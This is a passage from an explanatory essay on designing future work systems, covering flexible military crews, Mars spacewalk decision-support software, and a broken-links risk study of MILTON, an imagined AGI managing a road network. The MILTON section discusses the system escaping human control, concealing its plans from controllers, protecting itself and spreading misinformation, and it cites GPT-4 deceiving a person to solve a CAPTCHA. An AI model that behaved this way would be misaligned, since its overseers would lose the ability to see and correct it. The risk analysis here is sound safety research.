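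Naikar and Elix extended this in 2016 with a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows these options without tying them to particular situations. They argued that displays, training and automation must also support a flexible crew. A surveillance officer who may have to control fighters needs a console that allows it and practice in doing it. Their evidence that people reorganise themselves in this way came from existing workplaces, including the navy's aircraft carriers and an American fire department, where the first captain to reach a fire takes command and assigns roles as more crews arrive.

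Training people for several roles takes longer than training them for one, and a crew that can reorganise itself may lose time or misunderstand who is responsible, as the electronic support episode suggests. The walkthrough also gave a reason to keep someone permanently on the air and surface picture. A designer therefore has to decide which roles people may exchange and which they should not leave.

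It is also hard to show in advance that a crew will cope with something nobody foresaw. Researchers can partly test this by giving crews in a simulator an emergency that neither the designers nor the participants know about beforehand. Elix and Naikar have presented a case study of the diagram, but in 2016 their list of future work still included validating its concepts and finding out whether industry could use them.

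## Spacewalks on Mars: building a future workplace from a present one

The Australian researchers had nowhere to test their aircraft crew. A later project built a working imitation of a workplace even further in the future, a spacewalk on Mars. Karen Feigh, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and her doctoral student Matthew Miller spent four years finding out what an astronaut would need to run such a spacewalk without Mission Control. They described the work in 2019 and used it to argue for a general way of designing future workplaces.

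### A spacewalk without Mission Control

The plan for a four-hour spacewalk can exceed 50 pages and sets out the astronauts' work almost to the second, according to Georgia Tech. If something goes wrong, controllers in Houston decide what to do. Feigh, Miller and Pittman (2018), in *Working in Space*, describe three main consoles there, for systems, tasks and the airlock, with dozens of specialists in back rooms. The team condenses its advice for a single controller, one of only two people allowed to talk directly to the crew during a spacewalk.

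This arrangement depends on quick answers. Most of the talk between Apollo astronauts and the ground consisted of questions and replies, according to Elston, Keller and colleagues' recent *Review of Advanced Informatics and Display Systems for Extravehicular Activity Operations* for NASA. (Extravehicular activity is NASA's term for a spacewalk.) A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds. Mars is between about 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, and *Information Flow Model of Human Extravehicular Activity Operations* (Miller, 2015) gives a one-way delay of 3 to 22 minutes. Miller and Feigh use 4 to 20 minutes. With a 20-minute delay, an astronaut who reports a damaged glove will wait at least 40 minutes for advice.

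Of the 391 spacewalks NASA had carried out by July 2016, 28% involved significant incidents such as injuries, early endings or equipment faults. Miller and Feigh write that these incidents required immediate help from specialists on Earth. Hurtling through Space's *Marvin* (2018), a blog post by the project's programmer, quotes the same figure from Miller's 2017 dissertation, but in the quoted sentence Miller doesn't claim that every incident needed such help. The share of spacewalks that needed it may therefore be lower than 28%, though even half that share would be one spacewalk in seven.

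The obvious person to take over is an astronaut who stays inside. On the space station, this astronaut operates the robotic arm and watches the airlock systems while Houston runs the spacewalk. On Mars, an astronaut in this role could talk to the crew outside without delay, but would have to do much of what a large team does now. Nobody has done that job, so Miller and Feigh had no expert to observe.

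### Technology first or work first

Miller and Feigh represent the change from a present workplace to a future one as a move across a chart. One axis is the technology and the other is the work, including the people, how they are organised and what the job demands of them. Both will change, and Miller and Feigh ask which a designer should work out first.

Engineers on the technology-first path build a new tool to solve a present problem without working out how it will change the rest of the work. People then invent workarounds, the engineers revise the tool, and this repeats until the tool is good enough or the money runs out.

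Electronic medical records are one of Miller and Feigh's main examples. Studies they cite found that the records took longer to fill in and didn't fit the order in which clinicians worked. Using the computer also interfered with talking to patients face to face. The records could overload clinicians with information and still make their notes worse.

On the work-first path, the designer describes the future work and its constraints, and then imagines people doing it with today's tools. For Mars, this means imagining one astronaut with the plans and displays that Houston uses, but without quick answers from Earth. Tools that still work under those conditions can stay. The designer proposes new technology only after finding which tools fail and need replacing.

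This advice is sensible, but the case for it rests largely on selected failures. Miller and Feigh do not count the technology-first projects that went well, and electronic records have become standard in many countries despite the complaints. NASA's planning software gives some support to both approaches. Elston and colleagues describe SPIFe, a scheduling tool that NASA's Ames centre designed for mission planners. An attempt to extend it to astronauts failed because crews needed a mobile tool they could share. Studying the astronauts' work first should prevent this kind of mistake. But SPIFe's replacement, Playbook, improved through repeated trials in simulated missions and on the space station, which looks more like building a tool and revising it.

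Revising a design later is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix. A crew on Mars can't send its equipment back, and a fault may first appear while somebody is outside in a spacesuit. The work-first path is therefore easier to defend for Mars than for design in general.

The Mars study did not strictly follow this path either. Miller and Feigh write that they began without presupposing any solution, but the proposal in NASA's *Decision Support System Development for Human Extravehicular Activity* had already promised a decision support tool for astronauts. The two researchers also assumed that automation would help. By studying the work, they could determine what the tool should do, but they were unlikely to conclude that NASA needed a larger crew or different training instead.

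### Two years of watching and asking

Miller and Feigh planned three kinds of observation, adapted from Woods. In *natural history*, researchers study the work as people do it now. In a *staged world*, they place people in an imitation of the future setting. In a *spartan laboratory*, they reduce that setting to a few essentials so that they can control and repeat events.

The natural history took about two years. Miller, who spent 40 weeks at NASA's Johnson Space Center over the whole project, followed three space station spacewalks and a training exercise for a total of more than 30 hours. The researchers interviewed flight controllers and managers, and found others to interview through them. They went through recordings from the space station, the space shuttle and Apollo. They learned the controllers' vocabulary from the recordings, which made the interviews more productive.

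The researchers first drew an information flow model, a diagram of the people involved, the documents and tools they use, and the information they exchange. Cognitive work analysis doesn't usually start this way, but the researchers were new to spacewalks and needed to know whom to ask. They found that even people who understood the spacesuits and tools well did not always realise how much the ground team influenced events. A designer who studied only the astronauts outside would have missed most of the work that has to move from Houston to Mars.

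The researchers could also rearrange the diagram. For example, an analyst can move a job from Houston into the spacecraft and check which of the messages it depends on would then arrive too late.

The researchers next built two abstraction hierarchies, one for the people who run a spacewalk and one for the environment where it takes place. They concentrated on the top three levels. They then charted the functions against the phases of a spacewalk, much as the Australian team had charted work problems against mission phases.

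The two functions that stood out were tracking the timeline and managing life support. Controllers attend to both throughout a spacewalk and must consider them in almost every other decision. If an astronaut needs ten more minutes to free a stuck bolt, for instance, the delay uses up oxygen as well as time. Miller and Feigh prioritized these two functions for the crew member inside.

### From a controller's question to a requirement

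The researchers then used decision ladders to find out what controllers need to know. A decision ladder is a diagram of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it. One side runs up from an alert, through observations, to an understanding of the situation. At the top, the person weighs options against goals. The other side runs down from choosing a task, through planning it, to carrying it out. Experts often skip steps, as when a familiar alarm leads directly to a familiar response.

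The diagram separates the activities from the *states of knowledge* that they produce. Miller and Feigh concentrated on the knowledge because the activities depend on today's equipment. A controller in Houston might learn how much oxygen is left by reading a particular screen. That screen may not exist on Mars, but somebody there will still have to know how much oxygen is left.

The researchers started from what they had observed, wrote each state of knowledge as a question, and asked controllers individually whether the list was correct and complete. They found the ladders easier to explain in interviews than the abstraction hierarchies. They then turned every question into at least one pair of requirements, a method that Miller, McGuire and Feigh (2017) had already applied to spacewalks in *Decision Support System Requirements Definition for Human Extravehicular Activity*. The two kinds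 of requirement in each pair come from earlier work by Elm, Potter and colleagues.

A *cognitive work requirement* specifies a mental demand, task or decision with which the person needs support. An *information relationship requirement* specifies the context that turns raw data into information the person can use. Suppose a controller asks, "How much time can the crew still afford to lose?" An invented pair of requirements for this question might read as follows:

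- **Cognitive work requirement:** The person running the spacewalk must be able to judge, at any moment, how much spare time is left.
- **Information relationship requirement:** That person must be able to see how the time elapsed, the planned length of the unfinished work and the life support limit relate to one another.

Say that the astronauts have been outside for 2 hours 30 minutes. They have 3 hours 20 minutes of planned work left, including the walk back, and their oxygen requires them to be inside by 6 hours 10 minutes. The spare time is

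6 h 10 min − 2 h 30 min − 3 h 20 min = 20 minutes.

Now one astronaut starts breathing harder, and the limit drops to 5 hours 55 minutes. The spare time falls to 5 minutes, although nobody has fallen behind schedule. The second requirement is there so that a busy person doesn't have to make this connection from a clock and an oxygen gauge in different places, even if both are accurate.

A person with a paper plan and a pencil could meet both requirements, and so could a piece of software, so researchers can judge both methods by the same standard. Defining the requirements without specifying a tool also makes researchers less likely to copy an old tool into a new setting without asking what it was for.

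But the questions still come from people who have Houston's help. An interview about present spacewalks is unlikely to produce the question "Can this decision wait for an answer from Earth?", because today the answer is nearly always yes. Elston and colleagues point out that when communication is delayed, the ground team and the crew member inside will both need to know how long they have to influence what the astronauts do next. Researchers are more likely to discover needs like this by having people work with a delay.

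### Reefs, lava fields and a laboratory

NASA was already imitating missions on Earth, and Miller and Feigh joined three of these programmes: the Pavilion Lake Research Project; NEEMO, which sends crews to live and work underwater off Florida; and BASALT, in which people explored lava fields in Hawaii and Idaho as if they were on Mars. *Design and Development of Support Systems for Future Human Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, Coan and colleagues, 2017) lists field simulations from 2009 to 2016 with communication delays of up to 20 minutes.

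The researchers helped plan the timelines and supplied simulated life support software based on current displays. They took part in some simulations and silently watched others. They confirmed that there had been little formal research on tools for the crew member inside, and learned which performance measures other researchers cared about. According to Elston and colleagues, participants in field simulations since then have fairly consistently preferred text to voice under a long delay and found delayed voice unacceptable.

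These settings are only partly realistic. A volcanologist crossing real lava has to make real decisions about which rocks to collect, but on land nobody's air supply depends on the simulation. Large field exercises are also hard to repeat under identical conditions, so Miller and Feigh needed the laboratory to compare two designs.

In the laboratory, each participant played the crew member inside, while two stand-in astronauts carried out the spacewalk and a researcher ran the session. Some messages followed a script so that certain information always arrived at the same moment, but the rest of the conversation was free. To make the delays and overruns realistic, the researchers analysed how far Apollo astronauts on the Moon had departed from their timelines. Unlike the controllers in the free-flight study, these participants had to keep up with events.

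The researchers built two workstations to present the same basic information to participants. One showed what the job might look like if NASA took its existing tools to Mars. The other used Marvin, new software that the engineer Cameron Pittman wrote in his own time.

| Part of the job | Workstation with existing tools | Workstation with Marvin |
|---|---|---|
| Following the plan | Paper timeline and detailed procedures | Steps on a screen, which the operator clicks when the astronauts finish them |
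| Working out the spare time | The operator does the arithmetic | The software updates the estimate after each step |
| Watching life support | The operator relates the readings to the paper timeline | The software combines them with the timeline and stays quiet until it has an alert |
| Talking to the astronauts outside | Voice | Voice |
| Communicating with Earth | Delayed text | Delayed text |

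### How much better was the software?

The participants were doctoral students, according to Hurtling through Space. Miller and Feigh chose people new to spacewalks because nobody yet knows what a Mars crew's work will be, and because they thought novices would help them explore the limits of performance. Participants spent as much time in training as in the test.

The researchers collected ratings of each workstation and measured how well participants did the job. Sixty-four percent of participants rated the paper workstation only "slightly" effective for managing the spacewalk's tasks. Participants rated Marvin "very" or "extremely" effective for several important parts of timeline and life support management. They also performed significantly better with Marvin on nearly all the measures. They particularly liked clicking off finished steps, because this gave them an accurate estimate of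 progress and left them free to talk to the astronauts.

Feigh, Miller and Pittman's summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the differences. The 64% could be 7 people out of 11 or 64 out of 100, and a "significant" improvement could be small. The performance measures are better evidence than the ratings, because participants could easily tell which workstation was new and may have guessed which one the researchers hoped would do better.

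The comparison also favored Marvin somewhat, because Houston's paper plans work well for a large team and here one novice had to manage with them alone. It fairly tested whether NASA could take its present tools to Mars, and the result suggests that it shouldn't. But the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from four years of analysis. An engineer who had spent a week with a controller might also have thought of a checklist that calculates the time left. To test the work-first path, someone would have to give another team the same problem, let it begin with the technology, and compare the two tools.

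The dissertation abstract in Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Thesis Defense* (2017) presents the experiment as evidence for both the design and the requirements behind it. The evidence for the design is stronger, because Marvin met the requirements that the researchers tested and people did better with it. It is harder to establish whether these were the right requirements, because the researchers tested only a few of them and built the exercise around the same two functions. If they had overlooked something important, such as judging when to wait for Earth, participants could still have done well in the exercise.

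A companion paper by Miller and Feigh, *Assessment of Decision Support Systems for Envisioned Human Extravehicular Activity Operations*, also covers this experiment. Elston and colleagues report one of its findings, that the constraints identified by cognitive work analysis do not all affect the work equally. A designer with a long list of valid requirements may therefore still not know which ones matter most.

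Miller and Feigh admit several limits. They studied one kind of work, explored a small part of the possible designs, and had to make many assumptions about a mission whose spacecraft, suits and communications are not yet settled. They also did not return to the field simulations to test what they had learned in the laboratory, which would have shown whether Marvin still helped when the astronauts had unpredictable science to do and several teams wanted their attention. The method gives little guidance on what to simulate or how to measure success, leaving both to the researcher's judgement.

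### How much of the present work will carry over

Miller and Feigh's approach works only if a Mars spacewalk has enough in common with a present one. Some constraints are safe to carry over, since people will still need oxygen and batteries will still run down.

The purpose of spacewalks on Mars is less certain. *EVA Development in Exploration-Driven Human Spaceflight* (Caswell, Kostak and Young, 2025) points out that since Apollo, astronauts have gone outside mainly to install or repair equipment. The hardware largely determined the tasks, so planners could write detailed instructions. On Mars, astronauts will go out to explore. A twenty-minute delay, which would be a problem on the space station, may mean that they have found the most interesting rock of the mission.

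Miller and Feigh noticed this difference during the field simulations, and it was one reason they turned to Apollo. But Apollo is an imperfect guide. Its astronauts often departed from their plans when they found something better to do, and Houston was only seconds away by radio. On the second Apollo 14 moonwalk, the crew lost their bearings during an unexpectedly tiring climb and gave up trying to reach the rim of Cone Crater. On Mars, the person inside might have to make that decision, weighing the scientific loss against the risk. A better estimate of the time left would help, but that person would still have to judge how much reaching the crater was worth.

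Another assumption is that one person inside does the whole job, as in the laboratory. Elston and colleagues cite researchers who recommend two people, with one dedicated to the science, and in tests from 2012, crews liked having several people inside together. Two people could divide the timeline and the science between them, but they would have to keep each other informed, and a tool designed for one operator might not show either of them what the other had decided.

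A newer study, *Identifying cognitive capabilities required for optimal surface extravehicular activity performance*, takes the more traditional approach of analysing the tasks. It uses a cognitive task analysis with 15 astronauts and other experts to identify the mental abilities that astronauts will need on the surface and the risks if those abilities decline. Its focus on the astronauts doing the work complements a study of how somebody else should support them. Its experts face the same difficulty as Miller and Feigh's, because none of them has walked on Mars.

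### What NASA has adopted

Miller and Feigh report that NASA recognised their work in a 2016 competition on Mars spacewalks and adopted the software. They also write that they had to persuade experienced people that the crew member inside would need such a tool at all. For its Artemis missions to the Moon, NASA now plans to bring back a dedicated crew member inside who supports the astronauts on the surface. This fits Miller and Feigh's expectation, but it can't be attributed to their study alone, because earlier field tests had also shown how useful such a person was.

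The clearest success for digital timelines is a different program, Maestro, which NASA has used since November 2022 to support space station spacewalks. It compares expected progress with actual progress and lets the team rearrange procedures when plans change, so it does some of the same work as Marvin. But its development began separately, and it mainly serves the controllers on the ground. Its use in real spacewalks supports the idea that people need this information in one place, but doesn't show that one astronaut could use it to replace the controllers in Houston.

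In their review, Elston, Miller and colleagues conclude that digital support for the crew themselves is still far behind. NASA flew a wrist-worn electronic checklist on four shuttle missions but never adopted it, probably because it offered little advantage at the time. The most complete rehearsals for Artemis have not focused on moving work from the ground to the crew or on coping with delayed communication. The problem will be milder on the Moon than on Mars. Elston and colleagues expect one-way delays of 5 to 14 seconds near the lunar south pole, with occasional blackouts. A tool that fails there would be unlikely to work on Mars, and one that succeeds would still have to cope with delays many times longer.

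Researchers at the University of California, Davis, are now trying a more ambitious form of support. *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes AI systems that would reproduce and extend Mission Control's abilities inside the spacecraft or the suit. Miller and Feigh's questions would be a useful starting point because they describe what Mission Control needs to know without assuming who or what will find it out. But a crew member advised by several of these systems would have a job that no one in Houston does now. They would have to decide which advice to trust when the systems disagree, possibly before anyone on Earth hears of the problem.

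## A road network run by a general AI in 2050

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in charge of an Australian state's whole road network in 2050. Scott McLean and his colleagues could observe existing roads, but they had no example of an AGI running them. They called the imagined system MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, and listed 363 risks that it could bring.

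### Sixteen articles about AGI

Six of the eight authors had already looked for research on the subject. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 and found only 16 journal articles that met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of modelling, such as fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could combine to cause it. Two examined existing laws and risk standards, and one was a survey.

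The articles covered six kinds of risk. An AGI might escape its owners' control, have unsafe goals, lack sound ethics or threaten humanity as a whole. Developers might build an unsafe AGI in a race to be first, and institutions might fail to manage it properly. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents these categories as one of its risk frameworks.

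Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. The reviewers considered this a serious weakness, because most risk assessment methods require at least a description of the system's tasks and goals.

The reviewers found little modelling partly because they excluded books, preprints and conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. A wider search might have found more.

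Roads were a natural choice for a more specific study. Several of the authors had worked on road safety for years. They cited a World Health Organization figure of 1.35 million road deaths a year and expected governments to adopt AGI quickly to reduce that number. They also pointed out that road authorities had been slow to deal with the risks of earlier technologies, including mobile phones.

### Inventing MILTON

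MILTON would belong to the state government and have four goals: fewer deaths and injuries, less congestion, less environmental damage, and a road system that costs less and supports the economy. It would control driverless vehicles, electronic signs, roadside equipment and surveillance systems. It would communicate with police, officials and road users through apps, radio, social media and the vehicles themselves. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists would monitor it. The researchers assumed that people would still drive ordinary cars in 2050, so MILTON would directly control only part of the traffic.

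The researchers developed this picture in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which functions of the present road system an AGI could take over. If they had stopped there, they could have repeated the Substitution Myth, since they would have started with today's jobs and given some of them to a machine. But in the other two workshops they drew an abstraction hierarchy, starting with MILTON's goals and then asking what people, equipment and infrastructure the system would need. They also considered privacy, human rights, fairness and public trust, and noted possible consequences to use later in the risk assessment.

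Their main source on the present was a model of Australian road transport that shows who controls whom. They also used research on AGI and on new road technology, Miller and Feigh's work on spacewalks, and their own experience. Six authors then met in person for two days to turn this material into networks. The other two reviewed the results, and the six revised them until they all agreed.

### Three networks

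The networks came from a method called Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, or EAST. An analyst who uses it draws a system three times:

- The *task network* shows what has to be done and how the tasks affect one another.
- The *social network* shows the people, organisations and machines that do it, and who communicates with whom. EAST calls all of them agents, so a camera or a phone app counts as one.
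- The *information network* shows what the agents need to know and how those pieces of information relate to one another.

In MILTON's task network, two tasks are linked if one follows the other, they happen together, or one affects or depends on the other. The researchers used only five broad tasks, which contain 37 smaller ones, to keep the later risk analysis manageable. Readers can work out every link from the published scores and examples.

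| Task | Sends information to | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Road system operations | Road system monitoring, AGI system operations, public relations | 3 |
| Road system monitoring | Road system operations, AGI system operations | 2 |
| AGI system operations | All four other tasks | 4 |
| AGI system management | AGI system operations, public relations | 2 |
| Public relations | All four other tasks | 4 |

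The *density* of a network is the number of links it has divided by the number it could have. Each of the five tasks could send information to four others, so 20 links are possible:

density = 15 ÷ (5 × 4) = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

A density of 1 would mean that every task sends information to every other. Information travels easily in a dense network, but McLean and colleagues point out that when one task goes badly, the others are likely to suffer too.

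People monitor only one of the five tasks, AGI system management. According to the table, this task receives information from MILTON's operations and from public relations, but not directly from the tasks of running and monitoring the roads. The people supervising MILTON would therefore learn much of what they know about the roads second-hand.

The social network has 33 agents, including MILTON, its controllers, the police, cyclists, insurers and social media. The information network has 41 items, which include ordinary ones such as traffic status and complaints, as well as information about MILTON itself, such as its plans and its "imagination", by which the researchers mean the courses of action it simulates. Four of the researchers then combined the networks in a spreadsheet that listed the information that should pass along each link.

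### Breaking a link

In a broken-links analysis, the analyst removes these flows of information one at a time and asks what harm could follow. Stanton and Harvey (2017) introduced the method in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* as an alternative to lists of human errors, and proposed treating accidents as failures to pass on information. In 1987, for example, nobody told the bridge crew of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* that its bow doors were open, and the ship left harbour and capsized.

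Stanton and Harvey tried the method on a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet imitates a missile flying low over the sea towards a frigate. They broke 19 links between agents and 12 between tasks, and identified 137 risks. They found that the safety of the jet's pilots conflicted with that of the frigate's crew. The Navy had raised the jet's minimum height to protect the pilots, but the crew then had to practise against a "missile" that flew too high to be realistic.

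One of MILTON's links runs to the state government and, according to the spreadsheet, should carry crash and injury data, among other things. The analyst imagines that these data never arrive and works out the consequences. Suppose driverless cars start to crash into one another in a new way. MILTON has the records, but the government can't see the trend and doesn't change its road safety policy, so the crashes continue. The researchers recorded this as a safety risk.

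The analyst then restores the crash data and removes the next item. Without environmental data, the government can't manage the damage traffic does. Without financial data, it makes poor decisions about the transport budget. The analyst has now found three risks from a single link. The table lists some others from the study.

| Link | Missing information | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| MILTON to vehicle manufacturers | Crash and injury data | Cars protect their occupants no better than before |
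| Driverless vehicles to MILTON | Traffic status | MILTON plans poor routes and traffic slows down |
| Road system operations to public relations | Financial data | The public cannot see what the system costs and stops trusting MILTON |
| AGI system management to AGI system operations | MILTON's objectives | MILTON may pursue goals of its own and leave human control |
| MILTON to its controllers | MILTON's plans | The controllers don't know what it intends and can't keep it under control |

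One researcher, McLean, worked through all the links, and Paul Salmon, who leads much of the team's work on AGI, reviewed the results. They settled disagreements by discussion before the other authors checked the list.

### Counting 363 risks

Breaking links between tasks produced 141 risks, and breaking links between agents produced 222. The researchers sorted these 363 risks by the kind of harm. They put many in more than one category, so the numbers in the table add up to 488.

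| Kind of harm | From task links | From social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON protects itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

About 6% of the risks involve MILTON leaving human control, but this doesn't mean there is a 6% chance of that happening. The researchers did not estimate how likely any link was to break or how much damage would follow. A traffic report that never reaches a bus company counts as one risk, and so does a set of plans that MILTON never shows its controllers.

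The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. Safety depends on many of the 41 items, including crashes, hazards, incidents, road conditions and the behaviour of road users, while the economic risks come mostly from a single item, "financial data". If the researchers had split that item into fares, repairs and fuel taxes, they could have found perhaps three times as many economic risks from the same imagined road system. The totals therefore can't show that safety is ten times as great a concern as the economy.

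Several entries can also describe the same danger. In all five of the paper's examples of social links leading to a loss of control, MILTON withholds something from its controllers: its plans, behaviour, reasons, awareness or simulations. A system that hid its plans would probably hide its reasons too. Stanton and Harvey had already suggested studying what happens when several links break at once, but the MILTON analysis still breaks them one at a time.

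The list is more useful as a set of questions for designers. Somebody planning such a system could use it to ask who will send crash data to the car makers, how often, and what will happen if the data stop. McLean and colleagues concede that the harm from missing data may seem obvious, but they specify which data are needed and who needs them. Most of the articles in their earlier review could not be this specific because they were not about a particular system.

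They consider the 73 public relations risks new to research on AGI. If MILTON doesn't explain how well it is meeting its goals, people may distrust it and the government may have to remove it. Removing it because of poor communication would be a loss if it saves lives, but if it is dangerous, public anger might get it switched off. A designer who treats every loss of trust as a risk to reduce could end up protecting MILTON from justified criticism.

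The researchers also recorded whether each risk would interfere with learning. They judged that 68 risks would mainly keep MILTON itself from improving, 186 would mainly keep the road system from improving, and 108 would do both. For example, if complaints from the public never reach MILTON, it can't learn from them.

### Harm that arrives on time

A broken-links analysis starts with information that fails to arrive, so it is poorly suited to finding harm from wrong information that does arrive. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that a flooded road is dry. The message reaches MILTON on time and MILTON sends traffic down the road, all without a broken link. The line between missing and wrong information can be blurred. Stanton and Harvey describe the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which the pilots shut down the wrong engine, as a failure to communicate which engine was on fire. An analyst could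 stretch the idea in the same way to cover the flooded road, but would first have to think of the false report, and the procedure only prompts analysts to consider missing ones.

The study includes the case in which MILTON never receives its objectives, but it would be just as dangerous for MILTON to receive badly chosen ones. If a government told it to minimise road deaths, for instance, MILTON might close every remote road where ambulances are slow to arrive, cutting off the people who live there.

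McLean and colleagues derive the harmful goals they discuss mainly from existing theory and from thinking about the networks as a whole. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. This gives MILTON a reason to conceal its plans, and the broken link shows what the controllers would lose if it concealed them. As evidence that such behaviour is already appearing, the researchers cite an OpenAI report in which GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites) by claiming to be a human with a vision impairment. The incident is evidence that a model can deceive somebody to complete a task, but it doesn't show that the model wanted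 to avoid being switched off.

Some of the paper's most memorable dangers depend on links that work well. The researchers concluded that MILTON would probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians and would have to influence them through apps, the media and social media. Personal apps score highest in the social network for closeness to other agents and for how often they lie between them. MILTON could use such routes to spread misinformation. It might campaign to get human drivers off the roads, encourage insurers to raise their premiums, or make the roads harder for human drivers to use. An analyst who only breaks links would see the danger of MILTON being unable to reach people but could miss these other dangers.

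Conflicts between goals can cause harm even when the information is complete. Lower speed limits, for example, may save lives but lengthen journeys. The researchers think MILTON, with 37 smaller tasks to balance, might drop some or combine them in ways that its controllers don't understand. They suggest it might recommend abolishing the road system because roads kill people, cost money and damage the environment.

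These ideas belong in a risk assessment, but they can't be credited to the broken-links procedure. The team later added a second procedure, broken-nodes analysis, in *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues), which studied an imagined combat aircraft run by an AGI.

### A network with too many links

The description of the social network doesn't match its published size. McLean and colleagues write that they included only interactions between MILTON and other agents, and left out others, such as those between drivers and the government. If MILTON exchanged information in both directions with all 32 other agents, the network would have 64 links, but the paper reports 546.

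The scores for individual agents confirm that the network contains far more than MILTON's own links. Cyclists, for example, send information to 18 other agents, which would be impossible if they could communicate only with MILTON. The scores also add up to 584 links instead of 546, so at least one published figure must be wrong.

Most likely, the researchers drew a full network and then broke only the links that involve MILTON. According to the scores, MILTON sends information to 19 agents and receives it from 12, for a total of 31 links. If these links produced all 222 social risks, they averaged about seven each. That is plausible because one link can carry many items, and the 15 task links averaged about nine risks each. Every example of a social risk in the paper also involves a link to or from MILTON.

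If this explanation is right, the discrepancy does little damage to the list of risks. It matters more for what the researchers say about the network. They report a density of 0.51 and describe it as high compared with 0.20 to 0.26 in an earlier study of darknet markets. A network that contained only MILTON's links could have a density of at most

64 ÷ (33 × 32) = 64 ÷ 1,056 = 0.06.

The comparison therefore makes sense only for the full network, and so does the finding that apps could serve as a bridge between MILTON and cyclists. Readers can't tell from the paper exactly which network produced which result.

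The authors acknowledge that, because they concentrated on MILTON, they could not identify risks that arise between the other agents. If the police failed to tell the ambulance service about a blocked road, people could die, but the failure wouldn't appear on the list.

### Nobody outside the team

The same eight people imagined MILTON, drew its networks, broke the links and reviewed the results. They include Neville Stanton, who helped invent the method. The authors list the lack of outside validation as a limitation, but cite their long experience with the method and with road safety. They add that no experts are available, because as far as they know nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads.

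The last argument is weak. Nobody had worked with free flight or the unbuilt Australian aircraft either, but the researchers studying them consulted people who knew the existing systems. The MILTON researchers could have asked traffic controllers, ambulance dispatchers, truck drivers and cyclists, who all appear in the network in some form. A dispatcher who receives false reports every week might well have asked how MILTON would handle them.

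For the Navy exercise, an outside expert described the operation to Stanton and Harvey, commented on their networks as they developed, and agreed that the social and task networks were reasonable. The expert also told them that pilots differ in what they choose to report as a near miss, which supported one of the risks on their list. Even with this help, Stanton and Harvey warned that an analyst can't know whether an analysis is complete and should assume that it isn't. The MILTON team had more reason to expect gaps because they could not watch their system or interview anyone who had used it.

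Eight specialists can notice things that a single analyst would miss, and the MILTON researchers checked one another's work at every stage. But they reached agreement by talking, and people who have worked together for years are likely to share assumptions. A second team working from the same description of MILTON would be a better check. The differences between the two teams' lists would show how much depended on who drew the networks.

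### One machine, in the middle of the century

The researchers chose 2050 to match expert estimates that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. They cite two sources for these estimates, from 2011 and 2016, well before GPT-4. They describe the AI of their time as "narrow", able to do only one or a few tasks, but also mention claims that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence.

As of October 2026, "narrow" is a poor description of the leading AI models, which can write software, answer questions in many fields and work through long tasks with tools. People still disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. An arrival in 2050 is therefore possible, but a road authority would be unwise to assume that it has until then to prepare.

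An earlier date would also change the system. The researchers expected a mixture of driverless, partly automated and ordinary cars in 2050. If a government introduced something like MILTON in the 2030s, people would probably be driving more of the cars, so MILTON would directly control less of the traffic and depend more on signs, apps and persuasion. Many of the same links would exist, but those reaching human drivers would matter more.

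The assumption of a single government-owned AGI looks more doubtful than the date. In 2026, several competing companies develop the most capable models, and other organisations pay to use them. A state government would probably license a model instead of building its own. The supplier would then be an important agent, but the network's 33 agents do not include an outside AI supplier. Adding one would introduce new links to break. For example, if the supplier updated the model without telling the controllers what had changed, the controllers might go on trusting it in situations where it no longer behaved as before.

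Car makers, insurers and navigation services might also use general AI systems. Two navigation services could each direct thousands of drivers down the same side street because neither had access to the other's recommendations. MILTON might detect the resulting traffic jam only after it had formed. The analysis would leave out this kind of risk because it arises from interactions between agents other than MILTON.

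The study also excluded the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattacks, on the grounds that it was examining whether information arrived rather than how it travelled. It recommends separate research on security. But MILTON uses social media and personal apps, so it could hardly work without an internet connection. An attacker who took over that connection could stop messages or, worse, send false ones to both MILTON and the public.

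### The proposed controls

McLean and colleagues make several suggestions for reducing the risks:

- Developers should train the system on complete, varied and accurate data, and design it to cope when information is missing or unexpected.
- The system should have enough common-sense knowledge to recognise when data are implausible, and people should check its conclusions.
- Designers should set minimum and maximum priorities for its goals, or give it explicit rules for trading one goal against another.
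- The system should keep the public informed about how it is performing and respond to their concerns.
- Controllers should be able to see what the system knows, what it is simulating and what it plans to do.

The MILTON paper does not provide a control for each of the 363 risks, and it calls for more research to develop controls. In the Navy study, Stanton and Harvey wrote a remedy beside each risk, but many of these only restate the risk as an instruction. For instance, one risk is that pilots might not receive a document, and the remedy is that they must receive it. A longer list of such remedies would have added little to the MILTON paper.

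The researchers recognise that some of the proposals have drawbacks. MILTON needs widespread monitoring to do its job, and they ask how much surveillance people will accept. Filling every gap in its data would mean recording even more about where people go. The researchers also suggest that linking MILTON's information more closely may help as the system becomes more capable. This could let it respond faster to changes on the roads, but a false report could also affect more of its decisions before anyone noticed.

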